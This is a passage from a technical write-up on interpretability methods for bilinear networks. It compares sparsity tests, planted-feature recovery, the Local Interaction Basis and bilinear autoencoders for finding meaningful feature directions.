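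If later layers use the canonical directions as units, each direction should take part in only a few interactions. To check this, we use the participation ratio, $(\sum|w|)^2/\sum w^2$, to count the effective number of entries in the two cores next to the bond. Pearce and colleagues use the same measure for their eigenvectors. We then rotate the bond at random within the kept subspace many times, repeating the count after each rotation.

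Passing means that the canonical basis gives sparser cores than nearly all random rotations and that a deliberate search for a sparser rotation finds little improvement. It fails if its count is typical of random rotations or if the search finds a much sparser basis. For the network with outputs $a^2$ and $b^2$, with every direction scaled to length one, the counts are:

| Basis of the bond | Lower core | Upper core |
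|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ and $a-b$ (canonical) | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Random rotations average 3.3 for the lower core, so the canonical basis is slightly worse than chance. For the upper core, the canonical basis is the densest of all rotations. This test detects the problem that the gap test missed. But it only searches among rotations, so at best it finds $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, or a basis with one axis along $b$. Finding $a$ and $b$ together requires allowing directions that are not perpendicular, with some rule that fixes their lengths.

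The sparse interaction matrices in the SVHN model need this control before they count as evidence. Products with the constant dominate the model's first two layers, so most of the weight in each matrix lies in one row and one column. Any rotation of the other directions would leave it there.

### Planting known features

The most demanding test is to build a network around features we choose, hide them with random gauge transformations, and see whether the method recovers them. The method passes if each planted feature has a cosine close to 1 with a different recovered direction. In the overlapping example, the first canonical direction has a cosine of 0.89 with both features, and the second has cosines of 0.45 and −0.45 with them, so neither direction matches either feature.

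A pass is stronger evidence for some choices of features than for others. The Schmidt decomposition will always recover perpendicular features of different strengths, because it assumes that structure. A fair test also needs overlapping features, features of equal strength, and more features than the bond has dimensions. It should also include trained networks, since training may produce arrangements that nobody would build by hand.

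The digit challenge that Pearce and colleagues solved is a published test of this kind on a trained single layer. The secret target image was the planted feature, and the leading eigenvector recovered it. However, this was the only important feature, so it could not overlap with others.

Nema and colleagues trained networks on tasks whose exact rule is known, including addition modulo 97. For each possible sum, the correct interaction matrix combines 97 waves of equal strength. They used entropy to measure how widely each learned matrix spreads over all pairs of frequencies. The correct matrix has an entropy of $\log97\approx4.57$. They report that multiplicative networks recover the true operators, unlike networks with pointwise activation functions. This tests recovery of the whole operator, whose structure is known in advance. Because the entropy ignores the phase of every wave, a good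 score doesn't show that a method has found particular axes within the plane of each frequency.

Their theory also predicts that when features $a$ and $b$ overlap and the target is $aa^\top+bb^\top$, the modes that grow independently are $a+b$ and $a-b$. Deleting the $a+b$ mode leaves $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$, which still contains both features. Deleting a mode can therefore remove one ability without harming another only if the abilities correspond to perpendicular directions.

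### Bases chosen for sparsity

One can also make sparsity part of the method for choosing a basis, instead of testing an ordered basis for it afterwards. *The Local Interaction Basis* does this for the interactions between neighbouring layers, and it also drops directions that don't affect the output. On small models for modular addition and for CIFAR-10, an image dataset, it isolated the directions that matter for the computation, and the researchers could interpret them from graphs of their interactions. It didn't work well on two language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small. The interactions were sometimes sparser than in a basis from principal component analysis, which sorts directions by their variance in the data, but they were still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret.

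The method first rescales the activations, but it still chooses perpendicular directions afterward. For the outputs $a^2$ and $b^2$ with standard normal inputs, the rescaling stretches all directions equally, so $a$ and $b$ remain 53 degrees apart and the method can't return both.

Bilinear autoencoders drop this restriction, along with the limit on the number of directions. The version by Dooms and Gauderis turns an activation vector $x$ into thousands of products,

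$$f_j=(l_j^\top x)(r_j^\top x),$$

and tries to reconstruct all pairwise products $x_ix_k$ from them. Each $f_j$ is called a latent. To favour latents that are strongly active on few inputs, the training penalises the density

$$\frac{\|f_j\|_1/\|f_j\|_2-1}{\sqrt n-1},$$

where $f_j$ now lists the latent's values on the $n$ inputs of a batch, $\|f_j\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $\|f_j\|_2$ is the vector's length. The density is 0 if only one value is non-zero and 1 if all have the same size. Multiplying a latent by a constant doesn't change it, so the penalty can't be lowered by shrinking everything. On one layer of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, the density could fall from 0.6 to 0.2 without worse reconstruction. Unlike ODT, this method needs data for training, although the finished latents can be studied from their weights.

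Dooms and Gauderis report a similarity of over 99 percent between autoencoders trained from different random seeds. Their measure compares $B^\top B$, where the rows of $B$ are the latents. Rotating the latents doesn't change this measure, just as it doesn't change accuracy after truncation. The high similarity therefore shows that the overall reconstruction is stable, but it doesn't show that the individual latents are.

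Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compared autoencoders for the model Qwen 3.5 that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. The spaces spanned by the latents agreed by more than 90 percent when the penalties were similar, but individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50 percent. So a preference for sparsity doesn't single out one set of directions. They conclude that finding the "true" decomposition may matter less than finding one that is interpretable and reconstructs the activations well.

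Their other results suggest that a single direction is often too small a unit. They compared latents that square one direction with composite latents, which combine the squares of several. The composites reconstructed the activations better, and five dimensions captured most of them well. Reconstruction improved further when they removed the requirement that each composite use only a few squares, but most latents then used all the available dimensions, so the low-dimensional structure appeared only because of that requirement.

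In the earlier paper, Dooms and Gauderis show an example of such a unit, a subspace in which the first digits of years form a circle that is not centred on the origin. The plane of the circle has a meaning, but no particular pair of axes in it does. They inspected about 50 candidate subspaces and illustrate the most interesting ones. Roughly half had some non-linear structure, while most concepts appeared to be linear. Both papers leave causal tests of the latents to future work.
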